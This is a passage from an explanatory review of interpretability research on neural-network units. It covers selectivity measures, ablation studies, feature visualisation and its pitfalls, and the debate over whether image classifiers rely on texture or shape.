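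Recall at perfect precision avoids the problem of rarity. It is the share of a category's images that activate a unit more strongly than any image outside the category. A grandmother unit would score 1, and the best unit in the sample scored 0.08. By this standard, Gale and colleagues found no grandmother units for ImageNet's categories in AlexNet's hidden layers. In two newer networks, they also examined a few units that earlier researchers had classed as bus detectors, and these were no more selective.

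### Fully selective units in small networks

Some artificial networks do learn units that meet the strict standard. Gale and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Bowers and three co-workers of small recurrent networks built to model human short-term memory. Many of the units were perfectly selective for one letter or word, meaning that every input containing it activated the unit more than any input without it. These units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned letters or words one at a time.

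Bowers and his co-workers explained this by the "superposition catastrophe". If a network has to keep several words active at once and each is a pattern over the same units, the patterns blend, and it becomes unclear which words are active. A separate unit for each word prevents this. An image classifier such as AlexNet identifies one picture at a time, so it avoids the problem, which might explain why it has no such units. But the recurrent networks were also far smaller than AlexNet, and size alone could account for the difference.

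Fully selective units can also form in networks that do not have to hold several things in memory. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained small networks without any memory to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes. Usually up to 10 per cent of the hidden units were fully selective for one class. Switching off many units at random during training produced more of these units, and giving the network one output unit for each class produced far fewer. The strings in each class shared a block of ones. When the researchers randomly changed about 40 per cent of that block to zeros, the selective units disappeared.

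These experiments suggest that a network learns a dedicated unit when the members of a class share something simple and constant. Based on the effect of the output units, the 2018 study predicted that such units would be very unlikely in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier, and the later results for AlexNet are consistent with this. The 2018 study also suggested that they might appear in the middle and higher layers, but the AlexNet study did not find them there either.

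### Are single units better than random directions?

A unit is one direction in activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether the directions of single units are special. Using handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, they compared the images that most excited a single unit with the images that had the largest projections onto a random direction. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common with one another as those for single units. The shared feature could be, for example, a round stroke at the top of a digit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

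However, they judged the images by eye, and a viewer who is free to pick any theme can often find one in a handful of pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a fixed list of over a thousand concepts and a collection of images in which people had marked where each concept appears. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the places marked for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04.

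They then rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random. Suppose one unit detects cats and another detects lamps, so that a cat gives the activations (4, 0) and a lamp gives (0, 4). Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns these into about (2.8, 2.8) and (−2.8, 2.8). The second number is now the same for both, so the new second axis cannot distinguish a cat from a lamp. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and classify every image as before.

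The rotated axes matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the units did, and the number fell steadily as the rotation increased. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the rotated axes should have matched about as many concepts. This better test therefore contradicted the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions, at least for that layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, also reports a large drop for two further versions of AlexNet.

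The result is weaker evidence of how well the units detect concepts. If a unit and a concept each cover 100 pixels and share only eight, the score is 8 / 192 = 0.042, which is enough to pass the threshold. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the comparison between units and random directions is more reliable than the label on any one unit. They compared units only with random directions, and directions that researchers search for deliberately might match concepts better than units do.

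### Units that respond to unrelated things

One reason to search for such directions is that many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of different things. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune noticed this in many units in the layers just before the output. When they synthesised pictures to excite one of these units, they repeatedly got a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

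*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports an inspection of 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side. The researchers judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic and 6 per cent uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere between 64 and 88 per cent.

The judgement also depends on what counts as unrelated. The Spider-Man unit responds to a man in a costume, a spider and a written word, which look nothing alike but share a theme that a person can see, whereas a dog and a bathtub have no obvious theme in common. The same problem arises with the brain cell that fired to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow.

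*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) outlines a common explanation for polysemantic units, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Whatever the cause, the top 60 images for a polysemantic unit are a poor guide to what it responds to. If a unit responds strongly to dogs and slightly less strongly to bathtubs, all 60 may show dogs, and the unit will have perfect precision as a dog detector on those images.

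### Synthetic pictures and natural images

Feature visualisation, the method that produced the dog and bathtub, starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a unit's activation. The resulting picture is meant to show what the unit responds to. Le and colleagues used an early version to check that their best face unit responded to faces.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that pictures synthesised to reveal what a unit responds to can be completely misleading. They took a network in which one unit responded to feathers and another to donuts, then added a new unit that receives signals from both and a classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from synthetic pictures. For a photograph, the classifier blocks the signal from the donut unit, so the new unit responds exactly as the feather unit does. For a synthetic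 picture, it blocks the signal from the feather unit. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a picture of a donut, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

With a similar addition, the researchers made units display the Mona Lisa. Altering the pictures for every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce almost the same picture without reducing the network's accuracy.

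The manipulation proves only that a picture can be convincing without showing what a unit does, since ordinary networks haven't been altered in this way. Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks. If a synthetic picture for a cat unit captured what the unit does with real cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They found that synthetic pictures mostly activate different units.

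Pictures that strongly excite a unit help people predict what else will excite it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people such pictures and asked which of two new photographs would also excite the unit. People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with natural photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also faster and more confident with natural photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. However, the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range of responses, so the task was as easy as possible and did not test whether people understood its weaker responses.

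People find it harder to say what a synthetic picture shows. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 synthetic pictures, each panel for a single unit, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3 per cent of its output units, which are each assigned a category by design. Volunteers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so many of the other units may still respond to something recognisable.

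### Units in language models

Researchers found other selective units in language models after the sentiment unit. Gale and colleagues cite several studies of recurrent networks, including a 2019 study of units for grammatical number whose authors used the term "grandmother cell". Gale and colleagues proposed testing these units with the measures they had used on AlexNet, because a unit that seems perfectly selective in a few examples may have low recall or many false alarms.

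By 2026, much of this research had moved from studying single units to studying directions in activation space. In a 2026 review, Hu and colleagues conclude from work on image networks that how interpretable the units seem depends on the choice of axes. They add that directions learned by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, can be easier to interpret than units. In transformers, the question of what a single unit means applies mainly to the MLP blocks.

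Hu and colleagues do not rule out single units as an explanation, but they advise anyone who finds a selective unit to check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding the selective neurons. Similarly, the other 4,095 units add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but they might still carry much of the same information. A classifier that used only those units would show how much.

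## What happens when selective units are removed

### The sentiment unit and its neighbours

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the sentiment unit and trained a new classifier on the other 4,095 units to find out how much information about sentiment those units contain. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier labelled correctly in each of four collections.

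| Units available | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Donnelly and Roegiest found that deleting the sentiment unit lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and slightly raised it on the Stanford reviews. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random set of 100 units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit alone. The unit is still unusual, since it takes about 100 ordinary units to match it, but the information it carries is also spread across the others.

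The original classifier may have made the unit look more necessary than it was. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* describes training the classifier with L1 regularisation, a penalty on weight size that favours using few units. Such a classifier tends to rely on the best unit and leave out others that carry the same information.

Each new classifier could learn to read sentiment from whatever units remained. The experiment therefore shows that the information is redundant, but not whether the language model relies on the sentiment unit to predict the next character. The earlier finding that fixing the unit's value changes the tone of the model's reviews suggests that it does, at least in part. To test what a network depends on, researchers have to remove a unit without retraining anything else.

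### Choices in an ablation experiment

An experimenter ablates a unit by holding its activation at one value for every input, such as zero or the unit's average activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two in image classifiers and used zero in their main experiments. They found that the average did more damage, even though it might seem less disruptive to the next layer. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit often outputs exactly zero but may rarely or never output its average value.

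Experimenters also choose how many units to remove. Removing one at a time gives each unit its own score, while removing increasing numbers of units in random order gives an ablation curve, which shows how quickly accuracy falls. Finally, they choose whether to measure accuracy over all classes or on one class, and much of the disagreement about selective units comes from this choice.

### Selectivity and overall accuracy

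Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's mean-activity selectivity for the class that activates it most, using the formula (*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*), which also gave the monarch butterfly unit its score of 0.92. If a unit's average activation is 3 for cats and 1 for each of the other nine classes, its selectivity is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

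In ablation experiments by Morcos and colleagues, networks that generalised well depended less on individual units. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a training method that keeps each unit's activations within a standard range, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective.

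Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage done by removing it. In the digit network the rank correlation was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective a unit was, the less damage its removal tended to do. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might be a misleading way to understand a network.

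However, the index measures selectivity for classes, not for features that several classes share. Suppose a unit detects wheels and has an average activation of 3 for each of four vehicle classes and 0 for each of the other six classes. For any one of the vehicle classes, the unit's average over the other nine classes is (3 × 3 + 6 × 0) / 9 = 1, so its selectivity is 0.5, the same as the mediocre cat unit's. Morcos and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results. But they did not measure selectivity for features, and said that their results might not extend to it.

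### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but scored every class separately. They used AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although removing any single unit in the convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

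Both results can be true because overall accuracy is the average over all classes. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points (23 / 365), and small gains in other classes can offset even that. Removing a unit that matters for only two or three classes will therefore always have little effect on overall accuracy, even if accuracy on those classes falls sharply. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. Removing more selective units hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more.

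Among 365 classes, at least one might lose a lot of accuracy after any kind of damage to the network. Zhou and colleagues checked this by rotating the activation space at random and removing the rotated axes instead of units. Removing these random directions did less damage to the worst-affected classes than removing units did, so the units are specialised. When they removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most hurt a given class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

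Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that the class that suffered when a unit was removed was not always the one the unit was selective for. Zhou and colleagues used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would suffer most from its removal, and they were right 38 per cent of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

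How specialised the units are also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation and dropout (switching off random units during training) both reduced the damage to the worst-affected classes. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in most of their convolutional networks, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports a mixture of units, with some mattering for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

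### Ski resorts, trees and doors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for the units that a network relies on to recognise each of 365 kinds of scene. They removed units from the network's last convolutional layer, which had 512. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that scene from the others, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so that units that had seemed important only by chance could not inflate the result.

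The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The network could barely recognise ski resorts without those 20 units, but its accuracy hardly fell when only those 20 remained. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, whereas removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points.

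Removing the 20 units must also have hurt classes other than ski resorts, as expected given that they included detectors for snow and trees. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, while losing the ski resort class entirely could have lowered it by only 1/365, or 0.27 points. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a recognisable concept were important to many classes, which a class selectivity index is poorly suited to show. They had also picked the 20 units for their importance, so the experiment shows that a few units carry most of the information the network needs to recognise a class, but not that selectivity is a good way to find those units.

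Their second experiment did choose units for their selectivity. It used a generative adversarial network that had learned to produce realistic pictures of churches outdoors. They switched off the 20 units whose activity best matched the places where trees appeared. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while buildings stayed the same and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. These units help to produce trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must produce trees too.

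Switching on 20 door units added doors to the pictures. Each door had a size and style that suited the building, and doors appeared most readily where there was already a window. Switching on the same units at the same strength in the sky or on trees produced almost no doors. Their effect therefore depends on the activity of other units at that location, so "door unit" describes only part of their role.

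### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can only show what happens when a trained network loses a unit it has learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − *α* · (average selectivity),

where selectivity is the index that Morcos and colleagues had used. A negative *α* penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. The researchers left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for their classes, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

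In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity so that its average fell from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it got steadily worse. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting. At the strongest setting, the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

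A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to directions that mix several units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved to them. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the highest possible selectivity hardly changed.

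This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes. It is less relevant to how ordinary networks work, because a network trained without the penalty may still rely on its selective units, as the bed and waterfall units suggest. Like the earlier study, this one concerns selectivity for classes, and a network with low class selectivity could still have units for snow or wheels.

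### Face-selective units in recent models

The largest effect of removing selective units comes from a model designed to resemble the layout of the brain. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took an existing model for images, sound and text, assigned its units positions on a flat sheet, and trained it further so that neighbouring units would respond alike. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters of units that responded more strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or objects.

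When the researchers suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images, the model almost completely lost its ability to identify faces but could still classify bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects left face recognition almost intact. In the opposite experiment, driving 15 per cent of the face-selective units made the model report a face in nearly every picture. Driving the units for other categories had similar but much weaker effects.

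These effects come from whole groups of units, and the individual units need not resemble grandmother cells. In the face cluster the researchers measured, responses to faces exceeded responses to other things by only about a third of a standard deviation. The effects also don't seem to require the special training. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained networks on natural images without labels and also found that removing the units selective for a category impaired recognition selectively.

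Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, asked whether such units resemble the face, body and scene regions of the human brain. To select units in 35 trained networks, they used the same pictures that neuroscientists use to locate those regions. They then compared the units' responses to 515 photographs with brain scans of eight people. After correction for noise, the typical correlation between two people's responses was 0.98 in the face region. The best network fell 0.32 short of the human level for faces, 0.25 short for bodies and 0.31 short for scenes. The networks' face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and selecting units with a different set of test pictures produced a very different selection.

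Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the selective units and used the remaining ones to predict the brain responses. The predictions were almost as accurate as before, whereas predictions from the selective units alone were much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this study and the work of Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. But Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted a new prediction model after each removal and did not test how well the network performed its own task. As with the sentiment unit, the result shows that other units carry the information. It is compatible with the collapse of face recognition in Topo-Omni.

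### Redundancy and self-repair

A unit can matter to a network even if removing it changes nothing. One reason is redundancy. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one does no harm. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Amjad and co-workers found the same weak link between selectivity and importance when they removed units one at a time, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

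Another reason is self-repair, in which later parts of the network change their output after a removal and make up for some of the loss. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who found this after ablating attention heads in language models. The compensation was partial and varied across inputs. Self-repair requires no further training, because the later parts change their output in response to the changed input they receive.

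Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to a model's score for the correct next word, and a later head adds 1. When an experimenter switches off the first head, the later one adds 3 points instead. This ablation lowers the score from 4 to 3, so the first head appears to add only 1 point, although it had been adding 3. If the experimenter also holds the later head at its original output, the score falls to 1, a drop equal to the first head's full contribution. The first measurement shows how much the model's output depends on the head once the rest of the model has adjusted, and the second shows how much the head contributes in normal operation.

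Because of self-repair, a small effect from removing a part is only weak evidence that the part does nothing. This is a particular problem for researchers who use ablation to find the parts of a circuit. If a network compensates more for the loss of selective units than for the loss of others, selective units will look less important than they are, and a correlation like the one Morcos and colleagues measured will come out too low. Removing units in groups reduces the problem of redundancy, but it shows only their combined effect, so the experimenter still has to work out what each unit was doing.

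## Tests of the edge-to-object hierarchy

Removing units from an image network shows which ones matter, but the edge-to-object theory is also about how units build on one another. The sequence that LeCun and colleagues described, from edges to parts to whole objects, was the standard textbook account. In *Thread*, the introduction to a project called Circuits, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) refer to "the original narrative of deep learning".

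The theory claims that features become more complex from layer to layer, and that networks recognise an object by its shape, which they assemble from parts. The first claim has fared much better than the second.

### From the neocognitron to pictures of features

The theory predates the evidence for it. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network modelled on the simple and complex cells of Hubel and Wiesel. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) describes it as alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells work much like a modern convolutional filter followed by a ReLU, and C-cells average the output of neighbouring S-cells, an early form of pooling. The neocognitron learned without labels. For each new image, the S-cells that responded most strongly came to represent that pattern, and the connections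 that had excited them grew stronger. LeNet, a 1998 network for reading handwriting, kept most of this design but learned from labelled examples.

Part of the hierarchy follows from the network's design. If every layer uses 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer covers a 3 × 3 square of pixels, a unit in the second covers 5 × 5, and a unit in the third covers 7 × 7. Pooling makes this area grow faster. An early unit cannot detect a whole car because its area is too small to contain one, but the design does not determine what later units detect in their larger areas.

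*Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (Deza, Liao and colleagues, 2020) also gives a mathematical argument for building networks this way, taken from work by Poggio and co-workers. Approximating an arbitrary function of eight inputs to within an error *ε* can take on the order of *ε*⁻⁸ parameters, or 100 million if *ε* is 0.1. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it consists of seven functions of two inputs each. A deep network with matching connections then needs on the order of 7*ε*⁻² parameters, or 700 for the same *ε*.

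Deza and colleagues tested whether recognising objects has this nested, local structure. They scrambled small photographs in the same fixed way for training and testing, which keeps all the information but separates neighbouring pixels. Convolutional networks got much worse at recognising objects, but networks that connect every unit to every input were unaffected. Scrambling had far less effect on judging texture or average colour. Object recognition therefore seems to suit a network that combines local features in stages, although the experiment does not show which features a trained network combines.

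*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) produced the pictures that made the theory famous. Zeiler and Fergus took a network similar to AlexNet, picked one activation of one filter, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse down to the pixels. To reverse each pooling layer, they used a record of where the largest values had been, so that each value returned to its original position. The resulting image emphasises whatever in the input photograph had activated the filter.

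They selected filters at random and displayed each one's nine strongest responses across a large set of photographs. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. The fourth layer had filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

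These pictures are good evidence that features become more complex, but they have the same weakness as the precision score of the monarch butterfly unit, because nine images give little information about a filter's weaker responses. Not every filter fitted the hierarchy, since one in the fifth layer responded to the grass behind the objects.

The pictures also do not show which features the network uses to classify an image. Zeiler and Fergus examined this by sliding a grey square over three photographs. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the photograph. In a photograph of a car, the most active filter in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most.

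Another test covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and measured how consistently this changed a layer's activations. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose had more consistent effects (scores of 0.067 to 0.079, where lower means more consistent) than covering random places (0.107). In the seventh layer, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that the fifth layer represents parts of faces, but five photographs are too few to establish a general rule. None of these tests examined whether the network had built its face filters out of edge filters.

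### Edge filters and curve detectors

The theory is best supported for the first layer. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune, Bengio and Lipson noted that networks trained on natural images nearly always learn first-layer filters that detect edges at particular angles or patches of colour. These filters appear with different datasets and even with different training goals, including learning without labels. They are so common that researchers who find anything else suspect a mistake in their code or settings.

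Edge filters do not show that a network recognises shapes. Fur, bark and brickwork also consist of small edges, so a network that relied entirely on texture would need the same filters.

The Circuits project studied the next stages of the hierarchy in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and Carter, 2020) examines units that respond to curves of a particular orientation and reports similar units in several other vision models. Since a unit's strongest responses can be misleading, the paper also examines how one unit, 3b:379, responds to ordinary photographs across its whole range of activation.

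In a sequel, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it detects curves. Broadly, a curve unit receives positive weights from detectors for lines and smaller curves that lie along its arc, and negative weights from detectors at conflicting angles. They then rebuilt the mechanism as an artificial network that people can understand. This is much stronger evidence than the images that activate a unit most, because it shows how simple features combine into a more complex one.

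The same network contains other intermediate features, including detectors for boundaries, circles, spirals, triangles, eyes and very small heads, according to the project's overview of the first five layers, as reprinted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Many units in these layers are polysemantic, which blocked the original analysis. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the layers and found more curve detectors that fill gaps in the range of orientations.

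The claim that networks build complex features from simpler ones has held for early layers. But neither the curve circuit nor the list of early features shows that later layers recognise a car by assembling its parts.

### Recognition from small patches

A network can classify photographs quite well without assembling parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, so that each unit in its last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square of the image. The modified network, called a BagNet, scores each square for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, then averages the scores over all the squares. Moving the squares around would not change the average, so a BagNet cannot use the arrangement of distant parts.

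With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2 per cent of the area of a 224 × 224 image, the network had the correct category among its five best guesses 87.6 per cent of the time. With squares of 17 × 17 pixels it did so 80.5 per cent of the time, about as often as AlexNet. The network often relied on clues that a person would not think of. It recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a green background, because people who catch a tench are often photographed holding it.

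BagNets are a counterexample to the claim that all image networks recognise objects by assembling parts into wholes, but they do not show that ordinary networks work as BagNets do. Brendel and Bethge looked for evidence of that separately, using a texture-synthesis method to scramble photographs while preserving their local features. The scrambling makes many objects very hard for people to recognise, but it reduced the accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. The method matches statistics of a network's hidden activations, so it may preserve just what such a network needs to recognise the objects. It also does not work properly for ResNets.

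In another test, they covered several squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. For a BagNet, the effect of covering them all equals the sum of the individual effects if the squares are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for squares more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks, which apparently rely more on relations between distant parts.

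BagNets show how little information a classifier needs about the overall arrangement of an object. The classifier could still be relying on either texture or small shapes, because a square of 33 × 33 pixels can contain an eye, a beak or the corner of a book.

### Conflicting shapes and textures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks and people classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture belong to different categories. The best-known example shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers then calculated the share of answers that matched the shape, excluding those that matched neither shape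 nor texture.

People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these cases. AlexNet did so in 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet in 31.2, ResNet-50 in 22.1 and VGG-16 in 17.2. The networks usually classified images by texture instead, so a cat with elephant skin would typically be labelled an elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the training data had never included such pictures, so the networks may have done badly because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers then used style transfer to keep the images closer to photographs.

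The preference for texture came from the training images rather than the convolutional design. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. It chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Small patches seemed not to be enough to classify the repainted images. A BagNet with squares of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct category among its five best guesses 70 per cent of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10 per cent of the time on the repainted version. The full ResNet-50 reached 79 per cent on the repainted version. Training on repainted images also made the network more robust to most kinds of distortion, although not to blurring.

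### How training creates the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that much milder changes to training also reduce the preference for texture. They suspected random cropping, a routine step in which the network trains on randomly chosen pieces of each photograph, some covering as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such a piece may show a cat's fur but not its outline. When they trained a ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its share of shape choices rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. They then combined less severe cropping with colour distortion, blur and noise.

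| Training of ResNet-50 | Chose the shape (% of all images) | Chose the texture (% of all images) | Shape as a share of the two | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Also with stronger distortion and longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

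The final network usually preferred shape, although it had never seen a repainted image. However, it lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful clue. The table also shows that the headline percentage leaves out about 40 per cent of the ordinary network's answers, which matched neither the shape nor the texture.

Other experiments by Hermann and colleagues make it unlikely that convolutional networks have trouble learning shapes. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of many copies of a small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

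Networks that prefer texture also hold information about shape. The researchers trained linear probes on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, using images with conflicting shape and texture cues. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a probe identified shape 77.9 per cent of the time and texture 65.6 per cent, where chance was 6.25 per cent. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. Shape was harder to decode from the final layers of both networks. These results fit the distinction between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. The preference for texture arises partly because the last layers discard information about shape.

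### Removing one cue at a time

A network that classifies images by texture when shape and texture conflict may still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of making the two conflict.

They also found faults in the earlier experiment. The repainted surfaces carry colours and bits of outline from the second object as well as its texture. Style transfer covers the background too, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

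Burgert and colleagues cut 800 photographs in 16 categories into grids and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shapes. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy 20 human participants and several networks kept, as a percentage.

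| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
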